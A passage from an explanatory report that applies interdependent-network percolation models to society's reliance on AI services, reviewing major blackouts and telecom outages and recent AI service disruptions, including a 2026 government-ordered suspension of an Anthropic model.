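| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

After a 20% loss, the dependent pair does almost as well as the single network. Operators who had only seen it under modest damage would therefore have little warning of how it would behave under worse damage. The threshold is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite one, two random patterns of damage of the same size can have opposite outcomes if that size is close to the threshold.

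The collapse takes many rounds. Suppose the initial damage removes 40% of the nodes, slightly more than the pair can survive. In Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, A's giant component then contains 53% of the nodes. The failures in B cut the working share to 43%, and the failures they cause in A cut it to 39%. The losses then slow to about 1.5 percentage points per round, and after eight rounds 30% of the nodes still work. The losses then speed up again, and the last nodes fail in the fifteenth round. An operator could mistake the slow stretch for the end of the cascade. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest intervening during this stretch, when a small amount of resources might stop the cascade.

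Dependence also changes which networks are robust. A network with hubs, nodes that have far more links than most, survives random damage well on its own, because most of the deleted nodes have few links and the hubs keep the rest connected. But a hub fails when its partner in the other network does, and that partner may have only one or two links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for a given mean degree, a more unequal distribution of links makes a single network more robust but a dependent pair more fragile.

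### Partial coupling and self-sufficient nodes

Few real systems depend on each other completely. A data centre may have a diesel generator, and some hospital departments can work without software. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a share of the nodes in each network depend on the other. They found that weakening this coupling enough makes the collapse gradual instead of sudden. If every node in B depends on A, and both networks have the same sufficiently high mean degree, the change happens when about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. Below that level, failures still pass back and forth, but the giant component shrinks gradually to zero.

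If B depends on A but A does not depend on B, the decline is gradual too. In the same equations, with *k* = 4, B fails completely once A has lost about 60% of its nodes. The sudden collapse therefore requires substantial dependence in both directions. The imaginary hospital has a coupling of 0.75 to its supplier's data centre, but the data centre does not need the hospital's departments to run. The hospital can lose a great deal when the data centre stops, but not through the mechanism that Buldyrev and colleagues describe.

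The critical coupling also depends on where the damage falls. *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2016) models two networks that depend on each other equally and both suffer random damage at the start. For *k* = 4, the formula then gives a critical coupling of 0.5. Regulators could not take a universal safe level of coupling from this work.

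Yuan and colleagues mainly studied what they call reinforced nodes, which have their own resources and can keep themselves and a small group of connected neighbours working after the group loses contact with the giant component. A neighbourhood with its own generator is an example. For two fully dependent Erdős–Rényi networks, a sudden collapse becomes impossible once 17.56% of the nodes in each network, chosen at random, are reinforced. The exact value is 1 − e^(1/2)/2 for any mean degree. A smaller share is enough when the coupling is weaker.

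Reinforcement prevents the jump, but the decline is still steep. In Yuan and colleagues' equations, with *k* = 4 and 17.56% of nodes reinforced, about 44% of nodes still work after the initial damage hits 40% of the pairs. Without reinforcement, none would work at that level of damage. If the damage hits 50% of the pairs, only 12.5% of nodes still work, even with reinforcement.

The share that needs reinforcement also rises with the number of networks. For *n* fully dependent networks, it is 1 − e^(1−1/*n*)/*n*, or about 35% for three networks and 55% for five. The figure for two networks may therefore be too low for a hospital, which relies on electricity, water and telephones as well as software. Yuan and colleagues also tried their method on a map of the United States power grid. They coupled it to an artificial network because they had no data on the real network coupled to the grid.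 When the artificial network had hubs and the coupling was 0.65, reinforcing about 2% of the nodes was enough. But they counted only lost connections, not overloaded power lines, so the 2% is not an estimate for the actual grid.

Making the best-connected nodes self-sufficient protects a system much better than choosing nodes at random, according to the studies that Valdez and colleagues review. Min and Zheng (2017) found in *Correlated network of networks enhances robustness against catastrophic failures* that the risk of sudden collapse can disappear when hubs carry most of the connections between networks and connect to other hubs. If this holds for hospitals, a large hospital that many others rely on should get a fallback before a small clinic.

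### Distance, towns and regions

In a random network, a node is as likely to link to a distant node as to a nearby one. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) instead models two square grids, in which nodes link only to their nearest neighbours. A single grid keeps a giant component until it loses about 41% of its nodes. Two fully dependent grids, in which a node's partner can be anywhere in the other grid, fail at a loss of about 17%. Any level of coupling above zero makes the collapse sudden.

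The outcome changes when partners have to be close together. In *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) describe the effect of increasing the permitted distance. If every node's partner is at the same position in an identical grid, the same nodes fail in both grids, and dependence adds no damage. If partners can be up to a few steps apart, cascades stay local and the decline is still gradual. The pair is most fragile when partners can be up to about eight steps apart, a figure from Valdez and colleagues. Somewhere beyond that distance, a small hole that forms by chance can spread until both grids have failed.

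Gross and colleagues also describe a condition in which the grids survive scattered losses but not concentrated ones. Destroying every node within a critical radius of any point in one grid brings down both. This radius does not grow with the size of the grids, so in a very large system, losing a tiny share of the nodes can be fatal. Damage from a flood or an earthquake is more like this than like random failure.

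Countries also have towns, with many links inside them and few between them. Kfir-Cohen, Ben Porath and colleagues (2026), in *Two phase transitions in modular multiplex networks*, simulated systems built from such modules, in which every node has to stay connected in two sets of links at once. They found that these systems fail in two stages. In one set of simulations, each module had 10,000 nodes, with a mean of four links per node inside the module and ten links from the module to its neighbours. Their formula implies that the modules become disconnected from one another when about 29% of the nodes are removed. The modules collapse only at about 39%, as the original model predicts for *k* = 4. Between those two points, a town is isolated but intact. Whether its inhabitants have lost control depends on how much they can do for themselves, which the model does not include.

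The links between modules, or towns, affect how they separate in the first stage. Modules separate gradually if they connect only to adjacent ones, and abruptly if they connect at any distance. Long-distance links are normal for digital services, since a hospital can easily use a data centre on another continent.

### Models in which connections help

More links between networks can also make them safer, because some links share load rather than create a dependency. For example, when a hospital fills up, ambulances divert to the one in the next town. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) notes that real networks often have both kinds of link. When a system has both, part of it can fail suddenly and the rest gradually.

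In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) used a sandpile model to study links that share load. Grains of sand represent load and land on random nodes. A node that reaches its capacity passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then reach its own capacity and do the same. In the main simulations, each network had 2,000 nodes with three neighbours each, and a small share of nodes also had a link to the other network. As that share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed excess load and returned little of it.

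Beyond about 7.5%, the chance rose again, because each network passed more of its load to the other and every new link increased the total load that the system could hold. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, even while each network on its own was becoming safer. In *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2010), the advice therefore depends on whose risk counts, since adding links can protect one network but removing them helps prevent cascades that are large in both. The networks' owners might also disagree on the best number of links, because a network with less capacity than the other was safest with far fewer links than was safest for its partner.

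These results are compatible with those of Buldyrev and colleagues because the links do different things. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) poses a more serious challenge. It examines the original model's example, a power grid and its communications. Failures spread through lost connections in percolation models, but in a power grid, electricity from a failed line shifts to other lines, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali and colleagues simulated these flows on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and connected a growing share of the nodes to a communication network. A control centre used that network to detect overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed.

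Korkali and colleagues tried three versions, each with 5% of the nodes failing at the start. In the "ideal" version, communication nodes have batteries and survive a power failure. In the "non-ideal" version, they become more likely to fail as their area loses more power. More coupling made the grid safer in both versions, because the control centre could monitor and manage more of it. In the "vulnerable" version, a communication failure also immediately shuts down the generators and cuts off the customers at the same node, and more coupling made the grid less safe. When they ran the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same grid, more coupling always made the grid less safe.

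Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable version as unrealistic, since engineers design power systems to stop failures passing between the two networks. Their simulations show that dependence can be worthwhile if the service prevents more failures than it transmits. The model does not include AI, so the simulations do not show that this is true of AI services. An AI service that helps an operator run a grid resembles the two safer versions if the grid can keep working without it, and the vulnerable version if the grid stops whenever the service does. Counting connections would not distinguish these cases, because the difference is whether the operator has a fallback.

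Abstract models can understate vulnerability as well as overstate it. In a separate comparison that included no communication network, Korkali and colleagues found that the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow model than in a simple model of failures spreading from neighbour to neighbour.

### A laboratory test with superconductors

Nobody can test these theories by damaging a country's infrastructure under controlled conditions. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) built a small physical model of dependent networks from superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. They used two films of indium oxide, each of which behaves like a network of tiny superconducting junctions. They separated the films with a layer of aluminium oxide, which blocks electricity but conducts heat.

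Heat acts as the dependency links between the two films. When a junction in one film stops superconducting, it gives off heat and warms the junction opposite, making it more likely to fail too. If it does, the current in its film shifts to other junctions. Some of these then fail and heat their counterparts in the first film, so the damage passes back and forth, as in the mathematical model.

On its own, each film lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose, and regained it along the same path as the temperature fell. When strong enough currents ran through both films at once, they lost superconductivity together and abruptly. To recover, they then had to be cooled below the temperature at which each would have recovered alone. This lag, called hysteresis, occurred because the remaining hot spots stopped the superconducting patches from joining up.

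The lag matters for whether a loss of control would last, because a coupled system may need better conditions to restart than it needed to keep running. A power company might be able to keep its grid running with a half-working communication network but be unable to restart the grid with the same network. The films did recover once they were cold enough, so the experiment is evidence of delayed recovery, not permanent failure.

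The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) describes the superconductor results as validating the theory. The results confirm that feedback between two networks can turn a gradual change into a sudden one, but only in junctions that obey known physical laws. They don't show that the same happens among firms, which can look for another supplier when one fails.

Even among superconductors, the results depend on how the dependency works. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, simulated films in which heat spreads over different distances. Heat that spreads further affects more junctions, but each of them less. They found that long-range coupling can therefore help the films stay superconducting as they warm up, whereas in the abstract models it usually makes a system less stable. The links in their simulations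 can also transmit recovery, while those in the standard model transmit only failure. A junction that becomes superconducting again stops heating its neighbours, so they can recover more easily. Restored services could help each other in the same way, as when the return of electricity lets telephone engineers repair their network.

### From networks to organisations and AI services

When the model is applied to AI, the nodes of network A are organisations and those of network B are the AI services they use. The connectivity links in A are deliveries, payments and shared staff, and those in B are the connections among data centres, cloud platforms and pieces of software. A dependency link runs, for example, from a hospital to the triage service it cannot work without. A sudden mutual collapse also requires dependency links from AI services to organisations. Data centres need electricity, so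 if power companies came to need AI to run the grid, the two would depend on each other much as the power stations and computers do in the original model. For most organisations, though, the dependence is nearly one-way, because a data centre keeps running when it loses a customer such as a hospital. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about AI in the few industries that AI itself relies on than about AI in general.

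Researchers have rarely checked models of this kind against real infrastructure. *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (Mahabadi, Varga and Dolan, 2021) reviewed 31 studies that applied percolation theory to linked infrastructure, excluding models built for one particular industry. Only two used real data, and only one gave the links a direction. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of the original model, say that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms and do not predict how a particular system will behave. The 39% figure is therefore a property of a certain kind of random network, not the share of AI services that a country can safely lose.

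The assumption that each node has one partner fits AI badly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many AI agents to run on a few similar foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses. Each of these models would be a critical node, and the agents built on it would tend to share its faults. If 40% of organisations rented AI from one supplier, a single failure could disable them all, which makes the large initial losses in the mathematical examples easier to imagine. Hammond and colleagues add that new developers have produced cheaper models that match the best, which would make such concentration less likely.

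The original model has no substitutes, so a node fails as soon as its partner does. A real hospital could switch to another supplier or go back to paper records. Either option lowers the effective coupling, and Parshani and colleagues showed that weaker coupling can turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline. But another supplier helps only if it can take on new customers when everyone else needs a substitute too.

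The rule that only the giant component works is also too strict for many purposes. Valdez and colleagues say that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, partly because a section of a grid can work alone. Operators may divide a grid into separate islands to stop a cascade. A hospital cut off from the rest of the country can likewise treat patients until its supplies run out. In models where small groups of nodes can keep working, networks can decline gradually even when they are fully dependent on each other.

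Some AI failures make a node's output worse without stopping the node. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it the same factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Every step in that chain would count as working in percolation theory, even though much of the information was lost. A model that counts only working and failed nodes would not capture the failure of a hospital's triage software that still runs but gives bad advice.

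The original model leaves out repair, the missing element that matters most for whether a collapse is permanent. It assumes that failed nodes never recover, so its permanent collapses are not evidence that a real one would be permanent. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) relaxes this assumption by letting isolated groups of nodes reconnect to the giant component with a certain probability during the cascade, as a way to prevent or limit the destruction. Valdez and colleagues also describe a model of a single network in which failed nodes recover after a while. The network can settle into a condition where most nodes work or one where most have failed, and a finite network switches between the two from time to time. This suggests that a society might stay in a bad condition long after the original damage is over, but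 it gives no reason to expect the condition to be permanent. How long repairs would take depends on whether anyone still knows how to do them.

The models also contain no human decision-makers. The closest is the control centre in Korkali and colleagues' model, which loses its influence over any part of the grid it can no longer reach. In the other models, a network counts as healthy if every node works, even if nobody can change what the network does. The models therefore apply to losses of control through interruption and cannot represent lock-in or intermediation, in which the services keep running. They also omit people's responses to a cascade, such as disconnecting damaged areas or rationing the remaining services, so they may overstate the damage. They could also understate it, because the officials organising the response may rely on the services that have failed.

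## Blackouts and network failures in which operators lost control

Investigators have reconstructed several large blackouts and network failures minute by minute. Their reports provide evidence on whether failures pass back and forth between dependent networks, and describe how people repaired one network while another was down.

### Italy, 28 September 2003

The blackout that cut off almost all of Italy in 2003 is the standard example of mutual collapse. The official European investigation describes a different sequence of events from the one Buldyrev and colleagues used to introduce their percolation model. They wrote that the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of an internet network, which "in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". Valdez and colleagues repeated this account a decade later.

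UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, formed a committee of experts from the five countries involved and four others. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in Switzerland at 03:01 on a Sunday, when imports supplied about a quarter of Italy's electricity. A heavily loaded power line sagged as it heated up, and current jumped from it to a tree. The line tripped (disconnected automatically), and its load shifted to neighbouring lines. One of them, the San Bernardino line, now carried about 110% of its nominal capacity. The operators did not know that it could safely carry this load for only about 15 minutes.

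The only operator on shift at ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, first coordinated attempts to reconnect the failed line, but a protective device blocked them. About ten minutes after the line had tripped, the operator phoned the control room in Rome and asked the Italian grid operator, GRTN, to reduce imports by 300 megawatts (MW). GRTN did so within another ten minutes, but the reduction was not enough. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line tripped too, and about 12 seconds later Italy had lost its other main connections to the European grid.

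Asking Rome to stop pumping water into Italy's reservoirs would probably have prevented the blackout. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and Rome could have stopped them in about five minutes. According to UCTE, this would have made the system secure again. Under the checklist in the Swiss control room, the operator was supposed to ask for this, in Italian. ETRANS said it had told Rome about the failed line and the overload, but GRTN said it had heard only the request for 300 MW. Neither side gave the committee a recording.

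The national authorities also disagreed. The Swiss energy office (SFOE) blamed Rome for responding too slowly. In its *Resoconto dell'attività conoscitiva in ordine alla interruzione del servizio elettrico* (2004), the Italian energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, blamed the Swiss companies for asking too late and for too little. Whoever was right, the telephone call had gone through, and the operators lost control through delay and misunderstanding before any communication network failed.

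Once cut off from its neighbours, Italy had about 6,600 MW less power than it needed. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz (Hz). Power stations disconnect themselves at 47.5 Hz to avoid damage. Automatic systems slowed the fall by load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting users. They cut off pumps, factories and local supply that were using about 10,900 MW, more than the original shortfall. But generators producing about 7,500 MW also disconnected early, which left Italy at least 1,900 MW short. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the frequency reached 47.5 Hz and nearly all the remaining power stations disconnected.

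Similar defences had worked in May 1993, when most of the Italian grid lost 4,100 MW of imports and stabilised at about 48.8 Hz. They failed in 2003, according to UCTE, because the Italian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe as they separated. Voltages in northern Italy collapsed, causing power stations to trip. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) gives much the same explanation. The Autorità also found weaknesses in the defences themselves. It reported that 21 generating units had apparently disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, and that more than three-quarters of the distribution companies connected to the national grid had no equipment for automatic load shedding.

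### Whether lost communications spread the Italian blackout

UCTE lists the reasons 62 large generating units tripped. Exhaust gases overheated, voltages fell too low for the equipment, and boilers stopped because their pumps had lost power. Some protective relays had cautious settings and acted too soon. The list does not include loss of contact with a control centre. UCTE puts a few units under "other causes", but the examples it gives are faults such as low gas or oil pressure.

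UCTE gives no such breakdown for the small plants on local networks, which accounted for about 3,400 MW of the early losses, so a communication fault there remains possible. It is unlikely, though, because the collapse took two and a half minutes, and the first loss of control-room data for which UCTE gives a time began three hours later, at 06:31.

The claim of mutual collapse seems to have become stronger as it was repeated. Buldyrev and colleagues cite a weaker claim by Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, who wrote in *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (2008) that communication failures impaired the system for managing the grid and so had a "negative feedback on the restore phase". This concerns how long the recovery took and does not imply that the communication failures shut down any power stations.

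Rosato and colleagues' simulation did not test the feedback either, because failures could pass only from the grid to the internet. They joined a model of Italy's high-voltage grid, with 310 nodes, to a model of GARR, an internet network with 39 nodes that links universities and research institutes. They removed up to three power lines at a time, worked out how operators could best share the remaining power, and switched off any GARR node whose local supply fell below 75% of normal, a threshold they chose for lack of a realistic figure. Small losses of electricity had much larger effects on internet traffic.

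Buldyrev and colleagues describe the internet network in their example as a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which operators use to monitor and control a grid. But the only internet network in the study they cite is GARR, which carries research traffic.

The Italian blackout is therefore poor evidence for the sudden collapse in the percolation model. The mathematics does not depend on the blackout, but it is the model's best-known real example. The blackout also conflicts with the model's rule that every node outside the giant component fails, because one power station in southern Italy kept supplying the area around it while disconnected from the rest of the grid.

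### How lost communications slowed Italy's recovery

Communications mattered much more once operators began to restore supply. GRTN's plan relied on 24 generating units that could start without electricity from the grid, known as a black start. Crews would use these units to energise paths to larger power stations and gradually reconnect customers. Staff could carry out the first steps even with no communication.

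Much of the plan failed. According to the Autorità, most of the black-start units did not start on their own. Large power stations can also help by disconnecting from the grid and running at low output to supply themselves, but only 8 of the 31 units that tried this succeeded. GRTN had to rebuild most of the grid from the north, using electricity from neighbouring countries, and power returned later in the south.

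Meanwhile, parts of the telecommunications network were losing power. UCTE reports that the control centre in Rome had no data from the Florence area or the area north of Rome between 06:31 and 13:17. It also lost data from the Naples area from 08:50 to 12:03 and from the Palermo area from 08:50 to 13:17.

The Autorità adds that staff could not use the remote-control system from about 08:00 to 14:40, because the telecommunications equipment had inadequate emergency power. They used satellite links and sent crews to the substations. Terna, the company that owned most of the transmission network, carried out about 520 of its roughly 3,000 switching operations by hand. A manual operation usually took five to ten minutes, compared with one to five by remote control. Unstable communications or jammed equipment sometimes caused delays of an hour or two.

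Delays also led to further delays. Near Rome, the planned restart paths failed and operators lost a communications hub, so they had to find another route to the power station at Montalto. By then the station had cooled down, which made it slower to restart.

For part of the day, the two networks held each other back, because telecommunications needed electricity and grid operators needed telecommunications. Investigators disagree about how much this mattered. UCTE says that the first loss of data had little effect on the restoration time, though the later one complicated work in the centre and south. The Autorità says that the communication failures slowed the recovery, but it also blames much of the delay on power stations that failed to restart. Neither estimates how many hours the communication failures added.

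Crews may also have lost the option of following the restart plan on their own, which needed no communication. Terna told the Autorità that GRTN had withdrawn permission to do this and had directed every operation itself. The information GRTN supplied did not confirm Terna's account. If Terna was right, central direction made the recovery depend more heavily on the links that were failing.

The timing of the blackout also made recovery harder. The power failed before the pumps had finished filling the reservoirs, so hydroelectric stations began to run short of water during the day. GRTN asked distributors to cut off customers in the north in rotation to save electricity, but UCTE says the response was not effective.

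Half of the load had power again after six and a half hours, and 99% after 15 hours. UCTE says the last customer waited 18 hours and 12 minutes, but the Autorità's figures show some customers in Messina, Sicily, waiting until 00:35 the next day, about 21 hours after the collapse. The blackout left an estimated 177 gigawatt-hours of demand unsupplied. Rosato and colleagues mention disruption to railways, healthcare and financial services.

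### North America, 14 August 2003

Six weeks before the Italian blackout, a larger one hit the United States and Canada. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared that year's blackouts and found that they tended to begin with a minor fault, such as a line touching a tree, which other problems then made worse. In North America, one of those problems was that operators did not know their alarms had failed.

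The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*. At 14:14 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without warning. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three main lines in the area tripped after sagging into trees. Each failure put more load on the remaining lines, and smaller ones began to fail too. At 16:05 another main line tripped, and the cascade then spread too fast for anyone to stop. By 16:13 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power.

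The operators could have found out earlier. The company's computer staff knew that the servers behind the alarms had failed, and they restarted one, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. People at other organisations phoned about problems on the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own system showed none. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw reliability in the region, was supposed to notice such dangers independently. But its main analysis tool was effectively out of use for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

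The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the wider blackout, which cut off about 61,800 MW. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to order this but lacked effective control. They saw the grid through software that had stopped reporting changes, so they did not know that they needed to disconnect demand.

Parts of western New York kept their power, much of it from hydroelectric stations, and operators used this area to help restore the rest of New York and Ontario. Most customers had electricity again within two days, but some parts of the United States had none for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. "Lights Out", a 2012 study by Anderson and Bell, estimates that it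 caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

### The Rogers outage, July 2022

FirstEnergy's operators could have controlled their equipment if they had known about the faults. Engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, knew at once that something was wrong but could not reach the equipment to repair it.

Xona Partners (2024), consultants who investigated the Rogers outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traced it to a network upgrade early on 8 July 2022. Staff removed a filter that had limited how much routing information reached the central routers that direct the network's traffic. The extra information overloaded these routers, and they crashed within minutes. Rogers's mobile and fixed-line services shared them, so more than 12 million customers lost service. The company had rated the upgrade as high-risk but lowered the rating after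 the earlier stages went well, so the stage that failed received less scrutiny.

The network that engineers used to manage the routers also depended on the core. When the core failed, they lost remote access to the routers and to the error logs that would have helped them find the fault. Staff had to reach equipment in person, and engineers needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Many had trouble contacting one another because their own phones and internet connections came from Rogers, so some used SIM cards from rival companies.

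This is a clearer case than Italy of a repair system failing along with what it repairs, as the Mending Apparatus does in Forster's story. One network failed for an ordinary reason, rather than two networks bringing each other down, and the repair took much longer because the engineers depended on the failed network.

Rival companies offered to help, but Rogers told the regulator that it could not transfer its customers to them. It had lost access to the database needed to do this, and it said that no competitor could have absorbed more than 10 million mobile users at once. Most customers therefore had no immediate substitute, even though the market had several suppliers. People who already had a second connection from another company could use it, as some of Rogers's own engineers did.

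The outage lasted about 26 hours. Some people could not reach emergency services because their phones stayed connected to Rogers's masts, which were still transmitting, instead of switching to a working network. Interac, which runs Canada's debit-card network, also relied on Rogers, so customers of many banks could not pay by debit card. Rogers has since separated its management network from the core, which addresses the dependence that slowed the repair.

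### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators that succeeded UCTE, assembled a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the final report of March 2026, which attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that reduced their output quickly or disconnected.

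The mechanism in Spain was almost the reverse of Italy's, since the immediate danger was excessive voltage. Power stations disconnect when the voltage exceeds the limits of their protective equipment. Some of these disconnections allowed the voltage to rise further, which tripped more stations. The usual emergency response, load shedding, cuts off customers when supply falls short of demand. It was badly suited to this failure because cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage. The automatic defences operated but could not prevent the collapse.

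According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of the demand on their mainland grids. Control-room staff had very little chance to understand the failure and respond in 90 seconds, even with their screens and telephones working. Better information during the cascade would probably have helped less than better voltage control beforehand.

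Many people quickly linked the blackout to Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear power stations. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, describe the panel's explanation as a "perfect storm" in which the system could not control excessive voltage. They add that the government and some experts reject the claim that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. Digital Substation also interprets the final report as describing a failure to manage voltage rather than a failure of any one technology.

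Telecommunications failed more slowly than the grid. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that internet traffic in Portugal fell by about half when the power went out and was down by about 90% within five hours. In Spain it was down by about 60% at first and later by about 80%. Much of the initial drop must have come from homes and offices, where routers and computers had no electricity. The later decline is consistent with batteries at mobile-phone masts gradually running out.

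A card terminal needs electricity and usually a connection to a bank, so during the blackout many shops could not accept cards or had to close. Cash machines also stopped working in many places. In "Keep calm and carry cash", European Central Bank economists Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) discuss the blackout as a case in which banknotes remained useful when electronic payments failed. But cash helped only people who already had enough of it, and only in shops that could still open.

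Operators restored supply using hydroelectric stations that could start without power from the grid and electricity from France and Morocco. Recovery took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The blackout stranded trains, and rescuers in Spain evacuated about 35,000 passengers. It also contributed to several deaths, including those of three members of one family in Galicia who were killed by fumes from a generator they were using for backup power.

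### Restoring supply by hand in Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three regional distribution companies in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer rely on remote control of their substations, so staff drove to the sites and operated the switches by hand. They restored power within about six hours, without first repairing the systems that normally controlled it.

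The remote-control systems took much longer to repair. The companies were still operating under constraints in February 2016, when the US government's industrial cybersecurity team published an alert about the attack. People had electricity during those two months, but the companies' usual means of controlling the supply were impaired. In the notation of Chin and colleagues, the companies still had another system *s* that could achieve the goal, although it was slower and needed more people.

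The companies had that option because their switches still had manual controls and their staff still knew how to use them. The outage was also small enough for crews to reach the affected substations within hours. Italy's experience suggests that manual work is harder to rely on across a whole country, since even a few hundred manual operations took crews considerable time.

### Comparing the cases

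| Case | Trigger | What operators lost | What helped them recover | Recovery time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | A Swiss power line discharging to a tree | Time to act; later, data and remote switching | Foreign electricity, satellite links and crews at substations | 18 to 21 hours | Nearly the whole country without power; disruption to transport, healthcare and finance |
| North America, 2003 | Power lines touching trees in Ohio | Alarms and an accurate view of the grid | Areas that had kept their power | Two days for most; four in parts of the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | 50 million people without power; about 90 additional deaths in New York City |
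| Rogers, 2022 | A faulty network upgrade | Remote access, error logs and staff communications | Rivals' SIM cards and physical access to equipment | About 26 hours | 12 million customers without service; failed emergency calls and debit payments |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Excessive voltage and power-station disconnections | Time to act | Hydroelectric stations and foreign electricity | 12 hours in Portugal; 16 in Spain | Loss of power across both mainlands; failed telecommunications and payments; several deaths |
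| Ukraine, 2015 | A cyberattack | Remote control of substations | Crews operating switches by hand | About six hours for supply; over two months for full control systems | 225,000 customers without power |

These cases were chosen for their severity, so they cannot show how often operators lose control. Investigators rarely write hundreds of pages about a fault that a fallback contained in ten minutes. The selection therefore probably makes fallbacks look less reliable than they are.

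AI did not cause any of these failures. The alarm program in Ohio was ordinary software, and FirstEnergy had not delegated decisions to it. The cases are relevant to AI because an AI service can also stop, leave its users unaware of a fault, or depend on the same network that is needed to repair it. But they don't show how likely such failures are in AI services, and an AI system that made decisions could fail in ways that an alarm program cannot.

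People reversed all five failures, usually with help from systems the failure had not reached. Italian and Spanish operators had neighbours with working grids, and Rogers's engineers could use rival networks. Such help would be scarcer if a failure affected every country or supplier at once, and none of these cases shows how long recovery would then take. The companies and governments involved also wanted to restore service and still employed people who could do it. The cases therefore don't show what would happen if those in charge had no reason to give control back.

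## AI services that stopped or were withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

AI services often stop, and their users then have to wait, switch to something else or do without. These interruptions show how much people depend on AI, although most are too short to be a severe test.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The 17 providers that train and serve their own AI models had a total of 709 disruptions that affected software developers for between one hour and one day, averaging about 3.6 hours. Anthropic's disruptions lasted 838 hours in total and OpenAI's 887, or about 5% of the period for each company if none of its incidents overlapped.

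The companies themselves report much higher availability. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai, which amounts to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Part of the difference is probably because Wu counts the full length of an incident even if it affected only one of a company's developer tools.

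Users have also been complaining more about AI apps. The analytics company Ookla counted the days on which complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual daily number. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports 6 such days across four major apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of this increase may come from growth in the number of users, since the same fault produces more complaints when more people notice it.

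### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners to use in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

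The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to disable both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension also affected people who used the models through other companies. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Vercel, whose gateway connects software to many models, also suspended Fable 5. It told customers that it did not know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

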